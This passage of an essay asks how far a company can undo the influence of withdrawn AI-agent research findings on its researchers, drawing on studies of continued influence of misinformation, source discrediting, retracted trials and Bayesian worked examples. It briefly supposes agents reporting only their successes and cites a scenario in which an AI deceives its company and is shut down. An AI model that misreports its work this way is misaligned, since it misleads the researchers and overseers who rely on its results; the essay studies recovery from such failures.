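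A researcher may face the same kind of gap. Suppose she finds in her own tests that a new model is more honest, and the agents report that the new training method caused the change. When the company withdraws the agents' results, she still has her observation but no explanation for it. The method remains the only candidate she knows of, so she will probably keep thinking it is the cause.

Laurent and colleagues describe another explanation, in which the false information and the correction compete in memory. A cue such as the word "explosion" can bring the paint and gas to mind automatically, but recalling the correction takes effort. If a person doesn't make that effort, or recalls the correction too weakly, she reasons from the false report.

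Cohen and colleagues tested a simple version of this account by looking only at candidates for whom people correctly remembered which posts they had seen, including the refutation. The ratings still showed continued influence after two days. When people chose between two candidates, the results were less clear, perhaps because few cases met the memory condition. The ratings count against the idea that people had forgotten the correction altogether. They are weaker evidence about whether people thought of it at the right moment, because someone can recognise a refutation in a memory test without having considered it while rating the candidate.

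*To be continued*, a preprint reporting six experiments with 1,446 participants, found that people frequently relied on misinformation even when they recognised it as misleading. Those who knowingly used it relied on it more overall, and said it was relevant and explained things. The preprint proposes that people weigh the effort of revising an explanation against the discomfort of having none, and often keep the bad explanation. But the misinformation's influence fell after a debriefing, most of all among people who had identified it as misleading.

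Some continued influence may also be reasonable. Cohen and colleagues cite work that found notably more continued influence among people who did not believe the retraction. A researcher who thinks her company condemned its agents too hastily has a reason, good or bad, to keep some confidence in their results.

People may keep beliefs they inferred from a claim even after they accept its correction. In two experiments reported in *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail* (van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026), 263 and 429 participants read a false news report about fraud. The correction reduced their belief in the report more than it reduced their belief that the person concerned was dishonest by character. It did not directly address character, since someone can be dishonest without having committed this fraud. Similarly, a notice that withdraws 400 results about a training method does not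 mention the researcher's more general impression that deception in models is easy to fix.

These explanations can all be partly right. They also make residual belief hard to measure by asking about it. In the companion experiment to the one in the table, about 65% of students mentioned the paint or gas at least once as if nothing contradicted it, but only 13% named them when Johnson and Seifert asked directly what was responsible for the fire. Both figures include students who received no correction. A survey that asks staff whether they still believe the withdrawn results could easily miss how those results influence their other judgements.

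### Forgotten sources

The people in these experiments had usually read the false claim within the hour and could tell which claim the correction was about. After several months, a researcher may remember a conclusion but not where it came from. She may even mistake it for a new idea of her own, an error psychologists call cryptomnesia.

Brown and Murphy (1989), in *Cryptomnesia*, asked people in groups of four to take turns naming members of a category, such as sports. Each person then tried to recall their own answers and to think of new ones. About 3% to 9% of the answers they gave were other people's, even though the experimenters had told everyone not to repeat those.

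Working on an idea seems to make this worse. In *Elaboration Inflation*, Stark and Perfect (2006) had people work in groups to suggest unusual uses for objects, then think of ways to improve some of the suggestions. A week later, people were more likely to claim another person's idea as their own if they had worked on improving it. Merely imagining the idea did not have this effect.

Improving an agent's idea is a normal part of research, and the mini-papers in Chen and colleagues' programme are partly meant for that. Nobody seems to have measured how often researchers come to regard such ideas as their own, and lists of sports are a poor guide to the rate. When it happens, a notice that the agents' work is unreliable will not prompt the researcher to reconsider the idea, because she thinks of it as her own.

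### Beliefs with and without records

Computer scientists have built programs that avoid this problem. *A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) describes a program that stores the reasons for each of its beliefs. Each reason lists the beliefs the program must hold, and those it must not hold, for the reason to be valid. The program holds a belief as long as at least one valid reason supports it, and does not let beliefs support each other in a circle. When it drops a belief, it rechecks every belief that depended on it.

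The second list is useful for plans that make sense only if some other belief is absent. Suppose a research team would test a rival training method, which is cheap to try, unless it believed that the first method worked. The agents report that the first method works, so the team shelves the rival. Then the company withdraws the agents' results. The table compares what Doyle's program would do with what a researcher might plausibly do.

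| Belief | Reason | Before the withdrawal | Program afterwards | Researcher afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' results are sound | The company trusts the agents | Held | Dropped | Dropped |
| The first method works | The agents' results are sound | Held | Dropped | Weakened |
| The rival is cheap to test | An engineer's estimate | Held | Held | Held |
| We should test the rival | It is cheap, and we do not believe that the first method works | Not held | Held | Not held |

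The program removes the belief that the first method works without adding the belief that it fails. This is the right response when a company withdraws evidence without refuting it. The program also restores the plan to test the rival. If a human team had separately found that the first method works, the program would keep that belief, since one valid reason is enough.

The researcher remembers that the team decided against the rival, but not why. Harman (1986), in *Change in View*, argues that people normally don't keep track of why they believe most things, and that trying to would clutter their minds. He thinks a person should give up a belief if she actively believes that her reasons for it are bad. But she need not give up every belief whose reasons she has forgotten, because she would then lose most of what she knows. On this view, the researcher is not being irrational when she doesn't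 reconsider the rival, because she has no way of noticing that the withdrawal concerns it.

Harman applies this to the debriefing experiments, and suggests that people keep their beliefs because they do not realise that the discredited evidence supported them. This explanation fits a shelved plan after six months better than it fits the warehouse fire experiment, where students could still describe the correction they had read minutes earlier. In real research, forgotten reasons probably add to whatever causes residual belief in short experiments.

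Even a complete record of reasons would not fully solve the problem. A student who believes she did well at spotting real suicide notes may recall other occasions when she read people well. After the debriefing, these memories still support her belief, and the record would not show them as depending on the false score, so Doyle's program would keep the belief. But she looked for those memories because of the score, and might have recalled different ones after a low score. A researcher who reads that a method works may collect supporting evidence in the same way, by noticing several earlier results that seem to agree.

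### Judges and jurors

Judges have more practice than most people at setting information aside. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) tested 265 of them with hypothetical cases. Some judges saw information that the law required them to disregard, and others decided the same case without it.

Inadmissible information often affected the judges' decisions. They had difficulty disregarding a demand made in settlement talks, a conversation protected by attorney–client privilege, a plaintiff's criminal record and the sexual history of an alleged rape victim. This was true even of judges who had just ruled the information inadmissible themselves. But they managed to disregard a confession that police had obtained by violating the defendant's right to a lawyer, and to judge whether police had grounds for a search without being swayed by what the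 search had found. Expertise may therefore help people disregard some kinds of information, but it isn't a general protection.

The evidence on jurors is similar. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it supported, and an instruction to ignore it did not necessarily remove the effect. Jurors seemed more likely to comply when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible.

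These cases differ from a withdrawn research finding because courts often exclude evidence that is probably true, for example to protect private conversations with a lawyer. A judge who reads a privileged letter admitting fault has learned something real about the case, so it's not surprising that she finds it hard to decide as if she hadn't. A researcher whose company has withdrawn a finding as unreliable has no such reason to keep believing it.

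In *Inadmissible Testimony, Instructions to Disregard, and the Jury* (Kassin and Sommers, 1997), mock jurors read about an incriminating wiretap recording. They largely disregarded it when the judge excluded it because it was barely audible, but it still influenced their verdicts when the judge excluded it because the police had obtained it illegally. Findings withdrawn as unreliable resemble the barely audible recording, so the courtroom evidence may overstate how much they continue to influence researchers.

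### Scientists

Some evidence from psychologists is encouraging. In *Psychologists Update Their Beliefs About Effect Sizes After Replication Studies*, McDiarmid, Tullett and colleagues (2021) asked research psychologists to estimate the strength of certain published effects before and after four large projects tried to reproduce them. The psychologists changed their estimates in line with the new results, by about as much as they had predicted. The study found no evidence that they became more critical of a replication when it threatened their existing beliefs, or that a personal stake in an effect made them less willing to change their minds. However, they changed their estimates less than a Bayesian calculation suggested they should have if they trusted the replications.

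The study's participants are working researchers judging findings in their own field, so it is more relevant than most. But a failed replication gives them new evidence against a finding, whereas a withdrawal only removes evidence. A psychologist can respond to a failed replication without remembering what she thought before the original paper came out.

New evidence can make a residual belief matter much less, but it doesn't fully remove it. Suppose the researcher who stopped at 55%, when she should have returned to 30%, now sees the method fail in a careful human-run experiment, and that this result is ten times as likely if the method doesn't work as if it does. Bayes' rule divides her odds by ten, so her estimate falls from 55% to 11%. If she had started from 30%, it would have fallen to 4%. Her odds are still nearly three times too high, as they were before the experiment, but the error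 in her estimate has shrunk from 25 percentage points to seven.

Scientists can also be slow to abandon a wrong idea. In *Experimental Studies of Belief Dependence of Observations and of Resistance to Conceptual Change*, Nissani and Hoefler-Nissani (1992) gave people a training manual with a false formula that made spheres seem 50% larger than they are. Participants then measured a real sphere by filling it with water and pouring the water into a box. In one experiment, the participants were 19 natural scientists with doctorates who worked at major universities, and they repeated the comparison with a larger sphere. All but one held on to the formula, even though their own measurements contradicted it.

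The experiment shows how much trust experts can place in an apparently authoritative source, even on a question they could have checked with school geometry. It does not test continued influence, because nobody told these scientists that the formula was wrong. The psychologists in McDiarmid and colleagues' study, by contrast, knew that someone was testing the findings and answered questions about exactly those findings. A researcher who hears that her company has withdrawn a set of AI results is between these two cases. She knows there is a problem, but may not know which of her beliefs it affects.

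### Retracted trials

Medicine has evidence of how withdrawn findings affect a whole field. Journals retract clinical trials whose results they can no longer vouch for, but by then other researchers may have included those trials in systematic reviews, which combine all the trials on a question. In the VITALITY study, published in the BMJ as *Investigating the Impact of Trial Retractions on the Healthcare Evidence Ecosystem* (2025), Xu, Fan and colleagues identified 1,330 retracted trials and 847 systematic reviews that had used data from them. They then recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses from these reviews without the retracted trials.

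In 8.4% of the meta-analyses, the estimated treatment effect changed direction. In 16% the result gained or lost statistical significance, and in 15.7% the size of the effect changed by more than half. Meta-analyses of only a few trials were the most vulnerable. Sixty-eight reviews with distorted results had contributed to 157 clinical guidelines.

This influence passes through documents, so a guideline panel that has never heard of the retracted trial may still rely on an average that includes it. This can happen even when everyone has behaved sensibly, since a reviewer who finished before the retraction could not have known about it. But researchers can trace the influence because each review lists its trials. Xu and colleagues could remove the retracted ones and recalculate, much as Doyle's program would.

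The study did not measure what doctors believed. A doctor who read one of the retracted trials years ago may still favour the treatment, and may have taught younger colleagues to use it without mentioning the trial. Correcting the reviews and guidelines might eventually change her mind, but no reference list connects her habits to the retracted paper, and she cannot recalculate her belief without the trial the way a reviewer can recalculate an average.

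## Can people who have seen the findings be corrected?

Correction sometimes works, and how well it works seems to depend on how much is known about what went wrong. Suppose a company's agents produced 400 results, and the company wants to undo their effect on the researchers who read them. It could send any of four messages.

| Remedy | Example | What the company has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "AI agents produced these results." | Where the results came from |
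| Warning | "AI agents make mistakes, so be careful." | That such agents are sometimes wrong |
| Source discrediting | "We no longer trust the agents that produced these results." | That these agents are unreliable |
| Specific correction | "Result 212 is wrong, because the training data included the test questions." | Which result is wrong, and why |

A company can use labels and warnings before anyone has found a mistake, so they would be the most convenient remedies if they worked.

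### Labels and warnings

Labelling a message as AI-generated seems to do very little to reduce its persuasive effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message from GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but the label did not significantly change the message's effect. The difference from no label was 0.1 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the effect.

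The word "expert" may have offset some of the suspicion that an AI label would otherwise cause. Gallegos and colleagues also suggest that AI-written arguments are credible whoever the author is, because they tend to be logical and full of evidence. That description fits a research summary even better than a political message. A vaguer label did no better in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told some Spanish speakers that part of the material they were reading about gender came from an AI, and this did not affect how much people agreed with it.

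A researcher who opens an agent's file already knows where it came from. Only people who hear about the result from a colleague could learn something new from a label, and they are the least likely to see the label.

Warnings look more promising, at least on an easy task. Vicente and Matute's 2023 experiments with an invented disease showed that people kept making a biased AI's mistakes after its advice stopped. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) repeated the task but told some participants beforehand that the AI could be wrong.

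In Experiment 1, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and another read the equivalent statement that 80% were correct. In Experiments 2 and 3, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, the warning was only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the critical samples once they no longer had the AI.

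| | No warning | Warning | Never had the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 19% | 7% ("20% wrong"), 13% ("80% correct") | – |
| Experiment 2 | 24–31% | 13–14% | – |
| Experiment 3 | 24% | 15% | 6% |

(Experiment 2 has ranges because the AI wrongly diagnosed the disease for half of the participants and wrongly ruled it out for the other half.)

The warned groups made fewer errors in every experiment, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. In Experiment 1, the differences at this stage were not significant. In Experiment 2, the warning significantly reduced errors over the whole task, including the part with the AI. In Experiment 3, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly. Vicente and Matute point out that only the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never had the AI. But the warned group's error rate was more than twice that of people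 who had never had the AI (15% against 6%), and a study of this size could easily miss a difference like that.

The warning in Experiment 3 also did little to reduce errors while people still had access to the AI. They misclassified 32% of the critical samples with a warning and 35% without one, compared with 4% for people working alone. No experiment found that warnings stopped people from applying the AI's bias to new, ambiguous samples.

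People who know how often an AI is wrong may still follow its bad advice. In Experiment 1, the students who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy followed its bad advice most often, yet afterwards they gave the best estimate of its error rate (22%, when the true figure was 17%). Telling students about the AI's errors did not make them worse at classifying the samples on which it was right. A company that wants its researchers to be careful should probably tell them how often its agents are wrong rather than how often they are right.

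The warning would have to come before the researchers read the results. Vicente and Matute's participants could watch for errors from the start, and anyone who doubted a label could look again at the colours of the cells. A researcher whose company withdraws 400 results gets the warning months too late and may have no quick way to check any of them.

Warnings failed in a setting without such an easy check. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments, people who wrote with biased AI suggestions shifted towards the AI's opinions even when they were told about the bias. The experimenters tried warnings before the task and after it, and Mor Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". The warning after the task is closer to a rollback, but the opinions were on political and social questions, where no experiment could have shown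 participants that they were wrong.

### Discrediting the source or correcting the claim

Source discrediting means telling people that a source is unreliable without saying which of its claims are wrong. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a more specific correction in two experiments, with 603 and 620 Americans.

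In the first study, people read a one-sided article by ChatGPT arguing that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Some first read a passage explaining that AI systems reproduce human biases and sometimes make things up. Everyone then rated seven statements about the subject, and greater agreement with the article's position counted as greater "reliance" on it. The passage lowered trust in AI-generated information, but people who read it relied on the article about as much as those who had not. ChatGPT's standard disclaimer that it can make mistakes had no detectable effect either.

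For the second experiment, ChatGPT supplied invented experts and statistics. After the article, some people now read a correction stating that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading and summarising the main criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced reliance on the article by 0.36 standard deviations. Discrediting AI beforehand reduced it by 0.25, which was not statistically significant. People who received both relied on the article less than those who received only one, and Spearing and colleagues could no longer detect its influence on them.

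The gap between correction and discrediting is small, although the results are often taken to mean that only correction works. If we picked at random one person who had read the correction and one who had received no help, the first would rely on the article less about 60% of the time. For discrediting, the figure is about 57%, and the two remedies did not differ significantly. The correction did not go through the article's seven misleading arguments one by one, and a more detailed one might have worked better.

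People can lose trust in a source and still reason from what it told them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for a chatbot that took the user's side in a personal matter: labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. So even if a company's researchers now speak badly of the agents, the company can't assume they have discarded the agents' conclusions.

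Spearing and colleagues suggest that their participants became more sceptical but did not know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. Researchers know far more about their own field, but if Bowkis and colleagues are right, the errors that survive review are mostly ones that researchers are bad at spotting, so a sceptical second look may not find them.

Discrediting a source works better in experiments where people learn about the source only after reading the claim, as they would in a rollback. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, gave 292 people short fictional news articles. In one, a health researcher said that a blood pressure drug also relieved menopause symptoms. A gynaecologist then said this was false, revealed that the drug's manufacturer had secretly funded the researcher,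 or did both.

On a scale from 0 to 10, people who never saw the false claims scored 4.11 for reliance on them, and people who saw them unchallenged scored 6.87. Discrediting the source lowered the score to 5.17, removing 62% of the increase. Correcting the claim lowered it to 4.62, removing 82%, and doing both lowered it to 4.17, removing 98%. If discrediting the agents also removed 62% of the increase for the researcher whose estimate rose from 30% to 80%, her estimate would fall to 49%.

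This result might not carry over to researchers who have seen AI-generated findings. The messages in this experiment discredited the source and also told readers to disregard its claim, so they were more specific than a general announcement about a source. Each source had made only one claim, which readers had seen moments earlier. A researcher would have to apply the announcement to hundreds of results and to whatever she had since concluded from them.

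A second experiment, with 564 people, tested a message closer to what a company would say about its agents, namely that the source had a history of false claims. The message removed about 70% of the claim's effect when the source was a person, but only about 58% when it was a media outlet. Ecker and colleagues had predicted such a gap because outlets publish a lot of work by many authors, and people may hold them to a lower standard. A programme that posts hundreds of results from many agents is arguably more like an outlet than a person. A researcher can accept that it made many mistakes and still think the result she remembers was correct.

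### A correction that worked

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that people can recover from an AI's false claims. In its four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI. Study 1, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. When the AI argued for the theory, belief in it rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale.

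The participants then read that the AI might have used false information and had a second conversation, in which another copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, ending about six points below where it started. Study 2 used GPT-4o with its normal safeguards, and the correction again lowered belief to below its starting level, this time by about three points.

These results are strong evidence that AI-induced beliefs can be shifted. But the correcting AI had an unusual amount of information. It had the whole transcript of the first conversation, which showed exactly what the participant had heard, and the first AI's instructions, which allowed that AI to invent evidence. It could also draw on a large public record, since many of the theories were famous, such as the claim that the Moon landing was faked. A separate fact-check rated 91% of the participants'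 theories as false. The company with 400 withdrawn results has something like a transcript, but it doesn't have the correct answers.

The study also can't show how much of the recovery was due to the specific rebuttals. Everyone who received them had first read the written notice about the AI, and no group received the notice alone. Discrediting may have contributed to the recovery, as it did in the work by Ecker and colleagues.

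It is good if a correction leaves people less confident in a false conspiracy theory than they were at the start, but the same result after a rollback would be overcorrection. A researcher who gave a claim a 30% chance of being true before seeing the findings should return to 30%, not fall to 24%, and that is harder to achieve than persuading her that a claim is false.

Another difficulty is that accurate claims can mislead. In Study 3, Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate arguments, and the share of its claims that were clearly false fell to about 6%. The AI still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.6 points on average, partly by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out context. Research agents could unintentionally mislead in the same way. If they ran 1,000 experiments and wrote up only the 400 that favoured the method, all 400 reports might be accurate.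 Someone who checked each report would then find nothing to correct, even though the reports together gave a false impression.

### How long corrections last

Costello and colleagues measured belief only immediately after the correction, and other research suggests that the effects of corrections can fade. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Chae, Groeling and Song, 2025) tracked the effects of fact-checks over time in two experiments with 6,983 people. People updated their beliefs at once, but most of the improvement disappeared within two weeks, according to a summary from Song's research group, *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026).

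According to the summary, people do not necessarily forget the correction, but it stops coming to mind when they need it, which fits the memory explanation of continued influence. Short reminders to think about accuracy made the corrections last longer. *Extend the power of a fact check with accuracy prompts*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, appears to describe the second of these experiments. It says that the effects of fact-checks on two political claims weakened after five to seven days, and that people who received reminders were more likely to hold on to the correction for up to two weeks.

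A company could easily send reminders without knowing which results are wrong. But in these experiments, a reminder could help people recall a fact-check they had already read, and a researcher who knows only that her company distrusts its agents has much less to recall.

Distrust can also fade. Kumkale and Albarracín's meta-analysis *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* examines cases in which a message from a discredited source becomes more persuasive over time. The increase was larger when both the arguments and the information discrediting the source had a strong initial impact, when people were more able or motivated to think about the message, and when they learned about the source after reading the message. These conditions closely resemble those of a good researcher who studies a set of results carefully and then hears that her company has withdrawn them. She may be properly sceptical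 in the week of the announcement but less so when she plans her next project.

One response would be to have an AI correct people whenever the subject comes up. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of help makes people better at judging claims alone. Over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items without the chatbot.

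The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. But when they then judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in the first session. Their accuracy before using the chatbot in each session fell by a non-significant 6.8 points over the same period. The study had no comparison group that never used the chatbot, so it can't establish that the chatbot caused either decline. Tiredness or boredom might be partly responsible. The study does show that a month of being corrected did not noticeably improve people's own judgement.

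Before their study began, Rani and colleagues had also removed the news items that their chatbot got wrong. A company that has just lost confidence in its agents can't screen out the mistakes of an AI that corrects its staff, so the corrections would also be unvetted findings. In Costello and colleagues' first two studies, the AI was about as persuasive when it argued for conspiracy theories as when it argued against them, so a mistaken correction could be as convincing as a sound one.

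### Correction requires a diagnosis

No experiment has compared these remedies after a rollback, but specific corrections will tend to be unavailable when the company needs a full rollback. Correcting a finding specifically requires knowing that it is wrong, and preferably why. If the company knew this about each of the 400 results, it could delete the bad ones and keep the rest. It discards all of them because its reviewers could not tell which were bad. That leaves mostly source discrediting, which appears to be the weaker remedy.

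This is an inference, and its strength depends on how much weaker discrediting is than correcting the claim. Ecker and colleagues found a clear difference, while Spearing and colleagues found a smaller one that could be due to chance. In both studies, the claim still had a detectable influence after discrediting alone, and the combination that removed this influence included a correction of the claim.

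Discrediting all the findings also discredits the correct ones. If 300 of the 400 results are correct and the announcement fully succeeds, researchers will stop relying on those 300 too. Correcting specific errors avoids this problem. In Costello and colleagues' fourth study, people who had heard an AI argue against a conspiracy theory kept their improved beliefs after a corrective conversation.

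Companies will often know only some of what is wrong with the findings. Suppose the team reruns 20 of the 400 results, chosen at random, and five fail because the training data included test questions. It can correct those five. It can also say that about a quarter of the untested results are probably wrong, though with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from roughly a tenth to a half. Researchers may remember the five named failures and treat the other 395 results as sound.

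The team might do better to find out what was wrong with the agents. If it can show that they reported only their successes, that would explain why all 400 results looked so good, without anyone having to check each one. The explanation could give people something to believe in place of the results, just as the petrol-soaked rags replaced the paint and gas in the warehouse fire. Nobody seems to have tested this on a large set of findings. The team would also still have to diagnose the research programme, though not every result.

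## How far does this limit a rollback?

Contamination makes a rollback incomplete, but it doesn't usually make it pointless. Deleting the files stops new work from building on bad data and code, whatever anyone remembers. How much else survives depends on an argument with five premises:

1. Researchers read unvetted findings and change their beliefs because of them.
2. Some of those findings are wrong, and the company doesn't know which.
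3. When the company withdraws the findings, part of the change in belief remains.
4. The same researchers choose and judge the work that follows.
5. The remaining belief affects those choices and judgements, and the new work doesn't correct it.

If all five are true, a programme can delete every suspect file and still drift back to its old conclusions.

The experiments with cells, faces and essays support the claim that people absorb an AI's errors, but few of the participants were researchers. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in science, describes a case that did involve researchers. "Bixonimania", an apparently fabricated disease, first appeared in preprints credited to a researcher who does not exist. ChatGPT, Gemini and other AI systems described the disease as real, and so did human researchers who relied on those systems' answers. The case shows that researchers can pass on an AI's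 mistake, though someone can cite a disease without firmly believing it exists.

If the company did know which findings were wrong, it could correct them individually, and much of the argument would no longer apply.

The claim that some belief survives the withdrawal of a finding has the most evidence, from fifty years of experiments. But the average effect is small, and the psychologists who revised their estimates after failed replications did so fairly well. It is reasonable to expect a research team to keep some belief afterwards, but not to assume that it will keep much.

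The company can choose whether to keep the same researchers in charge, but the people who know a method best are also the most likely to have read the agents' work on it. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, includes a rollback of this kind. In one of its two endings, a fictional company shuts down Agent-4, an AI that has been deceiving it, restarts an older model, and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. The stated reasons for bringing them in are to add expertise and reduce groupthink, not to replace people who had absorbed Agent-4's ideas, but newcomers would help with that too.

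The last premise has the least evidence. Nobody seems to have tested whether a research team returns to a withdrawn conclusion, and the answer probably varies with the kind of work. Without this premise, the argument still shows that a rollback is incomplete, but not that it fails. For a rollback to fail, the new work must also leave the old errors in place.

### What deletion restores

A company might hope that a rollback will restore four different things.

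| What the company wants back | Does deletion restore it? | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| The files | Yes, if the provenance record is complete | Finding copies that the record missed |
| Decisions based on them | No | A list of those decisions, and someone to reopen each one |
| The choice of what to study next | No | Reconsidering the plans from before the findings |
| The judgement of the people who review new work | No | Reviewers who never saw the findings, or new evidence strong enough to outweigh them |

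Most writing about unreliable AI research concerns the files. For example, *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) uses the term "epistemic pollution" for the contamination of scientific literature, peer review records, leaderboards and AI training data by unreliable work that looks legitimate. A company could delete the unreliable work from all of these and still have researchers who believe its findings.

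Decisions need separate attention because they take effect outside the files. Suppose the agents reported that an honesty test added nothing, and the team removed it from the checks a model must pass before release. Deleting the report doesn't put the test back. Someone has to remember that the team removed it because of the report, or find a record of that reason. Other decisions are hard to reverse even when the reason is known, such as releasing a model or cancelling a project whose engineers have since left.

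In 2020, Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing software, which its police had used to decide where to send officers. But the psychologist Celeste Kidd suggested in Scientific American, without reporting a measurement, that officials may have internalised the software's likely bias after years of use. If so, they could keep sending officers to the same streets out of habit.

A team can recover its earlier plans more easily than its earlier judgement. If it wrote down its priorities in January, it can reread them in June, after withdrawing everything the agents produced in between. But the people deciding whether to follow the January plan have read the agents' results, and may now think the plan naive.

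### A worked example

A small leftover belief can become a large one when several people share it. Suppose a researcher gives a training method a 50% chance of working, and the agents' results raise this to 80%. The company then withdraws the results, and she gives up 70% of the increase.

It is easiest to measure the change in log-odds. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% means odds of 1 and 80% means odds of 4. Evidence multiplies a person's odds, and therefore adds a fixed amount to their logarithm. Her log-odds rise from ln 1 = 0 to ln 4 ≈ 1.39. After the withdrawal she keeps 30% of this:

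0.3 × 1.39 ≈ 0.42.

Her odds are then e^0.42 ≈ 1.52, and her probability is 1.52 / 2.52, or about 60%.

Now suppose a manager with no opinion of her own consults three researchers who have all been through this. Each tells her 60%. If she treats the three answers as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds by 1.52 three times:

1.52 × 1.52 × 1.52 ≈ 3.5.

Odds of 3.5 are a probability of about 78%. The manager is now almost as confident as each researcher was before the withdrawal, although no valid evidence remains and the correct probability is still 50%. If the company adopts methods once they have a 75% chance of working, the three researchers' residual beliefs together would be enough for it to adopt this one, even though no single researcher's would be.

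In general, if each of *n* researchers gives up a share *r* of the change, the manager's odds are 4^(*n*(1 − *r*)). These odds depend heavily on *r*.

| Share of the change removed | One researcher | Three, treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 98% |
| 50% | 67% | 89% |
| 70% | 60% | 78% |
| 90% | 53% | 60% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 110% | 47% | 40% |

The last row shows overcorrection, which grows in the same way. With three researchers, each has to give up two-thirds of the change just to bring the manager down to 80%. Even if each gives up 90%, ten researchers are enough to bring her back to 80%.

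All these numbers are invented. The removed share of 70% is between the 62% and 82% that Ecker and colleagues found for discrediting a source and correcting its claim, but they measured questionnaire answers, not log-odds. Managers also don't usually multiply odds. A manager who averaged the three answers would get 60%. One who asked the researchers why they believed in the method might discover that they had all read the same withdrawn results, unless they had forgotten where the idea came from or had come to think of it as their own.

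### The restart problem

After the deletion, the team has to decide what to study. Its members all think the old method is slightly more promising than its rivals, so they test it first, with new data and code they wrote themselves. The test succeeds. The provenance record shows a hypothesis from a human researcher, human-written code and clean data, with no connection to the agents. To anyone who remembers the withdrawn results, this looks like independent confirmation by people.

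An experiment that would probably have failed if the method didn't work is evidence for the method, wherever the idea for the experiment came from. This is true even when an exposed researcher runs it, but her residual belief could in several ways make the test less demanding than it looks.

She might give the method extra chances. Suppose that it doesn't work, and that each experiment has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck. A researcher with no attachment to the method tries it once and moves on. One who is fairly sure that it works may blame a failure on the setup, change something and try again. With five independent attempts, her chance of at least one lucky success is

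1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

People did this long before AI. What the withdrawn findings change is which idea gets the extra attempts.

She might also reuse a flawed measure, like the researcher in the earlier example who counts only lies as deception and so gets the agents' result again. Or she might never test the rival method. Her result could then be correct, and the company would still end up with the second-best method because nobody tested the best one.

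*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) describes similar problems in AI systems that read the scientific literature. In "replication laundering", an AI-generated claim reappears later as if it were a confirmation. In "confident rediscovery", a system proposes a hypothesis that other research has already undermined. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a supply that runs down with use. A large multi-laboratory replication found little support for it in 2016, but a system that retrieved only the earlier papers would find many positive experiments and could propose the theory as a promising new direction. Chauhan is writing about what systems retrieve, not what people remember, and does not claim that current systems have already done all of this.

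The same reasoning suggests that a company can delete too thoroughly. If it erases all record of the withdrawn findings, nobody can later recognise that a "new" conclusion is one of the old ones. A sealed archive would let someone outside the team compare the two. A match would be a reason to examine the new result more closely and not to count it as a second, independent finding, though it wouldn't prove the result wrong.

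Better records can't solve the whole problem. *XScientist* (2026) proposes a detailed record for AI research, modelled on Git, the software that programmers use to track changes to code. Outside verifiers can attach signed statements to exact versions of files, but *XScientist* acknowledges that these statements cannot repair an invalid study design or make an evaluator independent if they are colluding with the people being checked. The limitation is similar for an exposed researcher, even though she isn't colluding with anyone, because a record of her files does not show whether her reasoning is independent of the agents'.

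### Should researchers give up the ideas?

Some of the ideas that researchers absorb from AI agents will be true, and losing them would be a waste. For example, the chess grandmasters who learned plans from AlphaZero would have gained nothing by forgetting them.

This is a good reason not to aim for complete forgetting. But a researcher can keep an idea as something to test while giving up the confidence the withdrawn results gave her. It also helps to test the idea alongside ideas the agents never promoted, since otherwise the agents still set her priorities.

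If she had never considered an idea before the agents proposed it, she has no earlier estimate to return to, so it is less clear how confident she should be. One reasonable standard is the probability that a competent colleague would give the idea after hearing it described without any results. If similar methods have worked about one time in ten, 10% is a better starting point than 50%, and much better than the 80% she remembers.

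This standard also covers a sound argument from an unreliable source. If an agent's explanation of why a method should work still holds when someone checks each step, it remains a reason to believe in the method, whatever the company now thinks of the agent. But the agents may also have influenced a researcher's judgment that the argument is sound.

### Results that a computer can check

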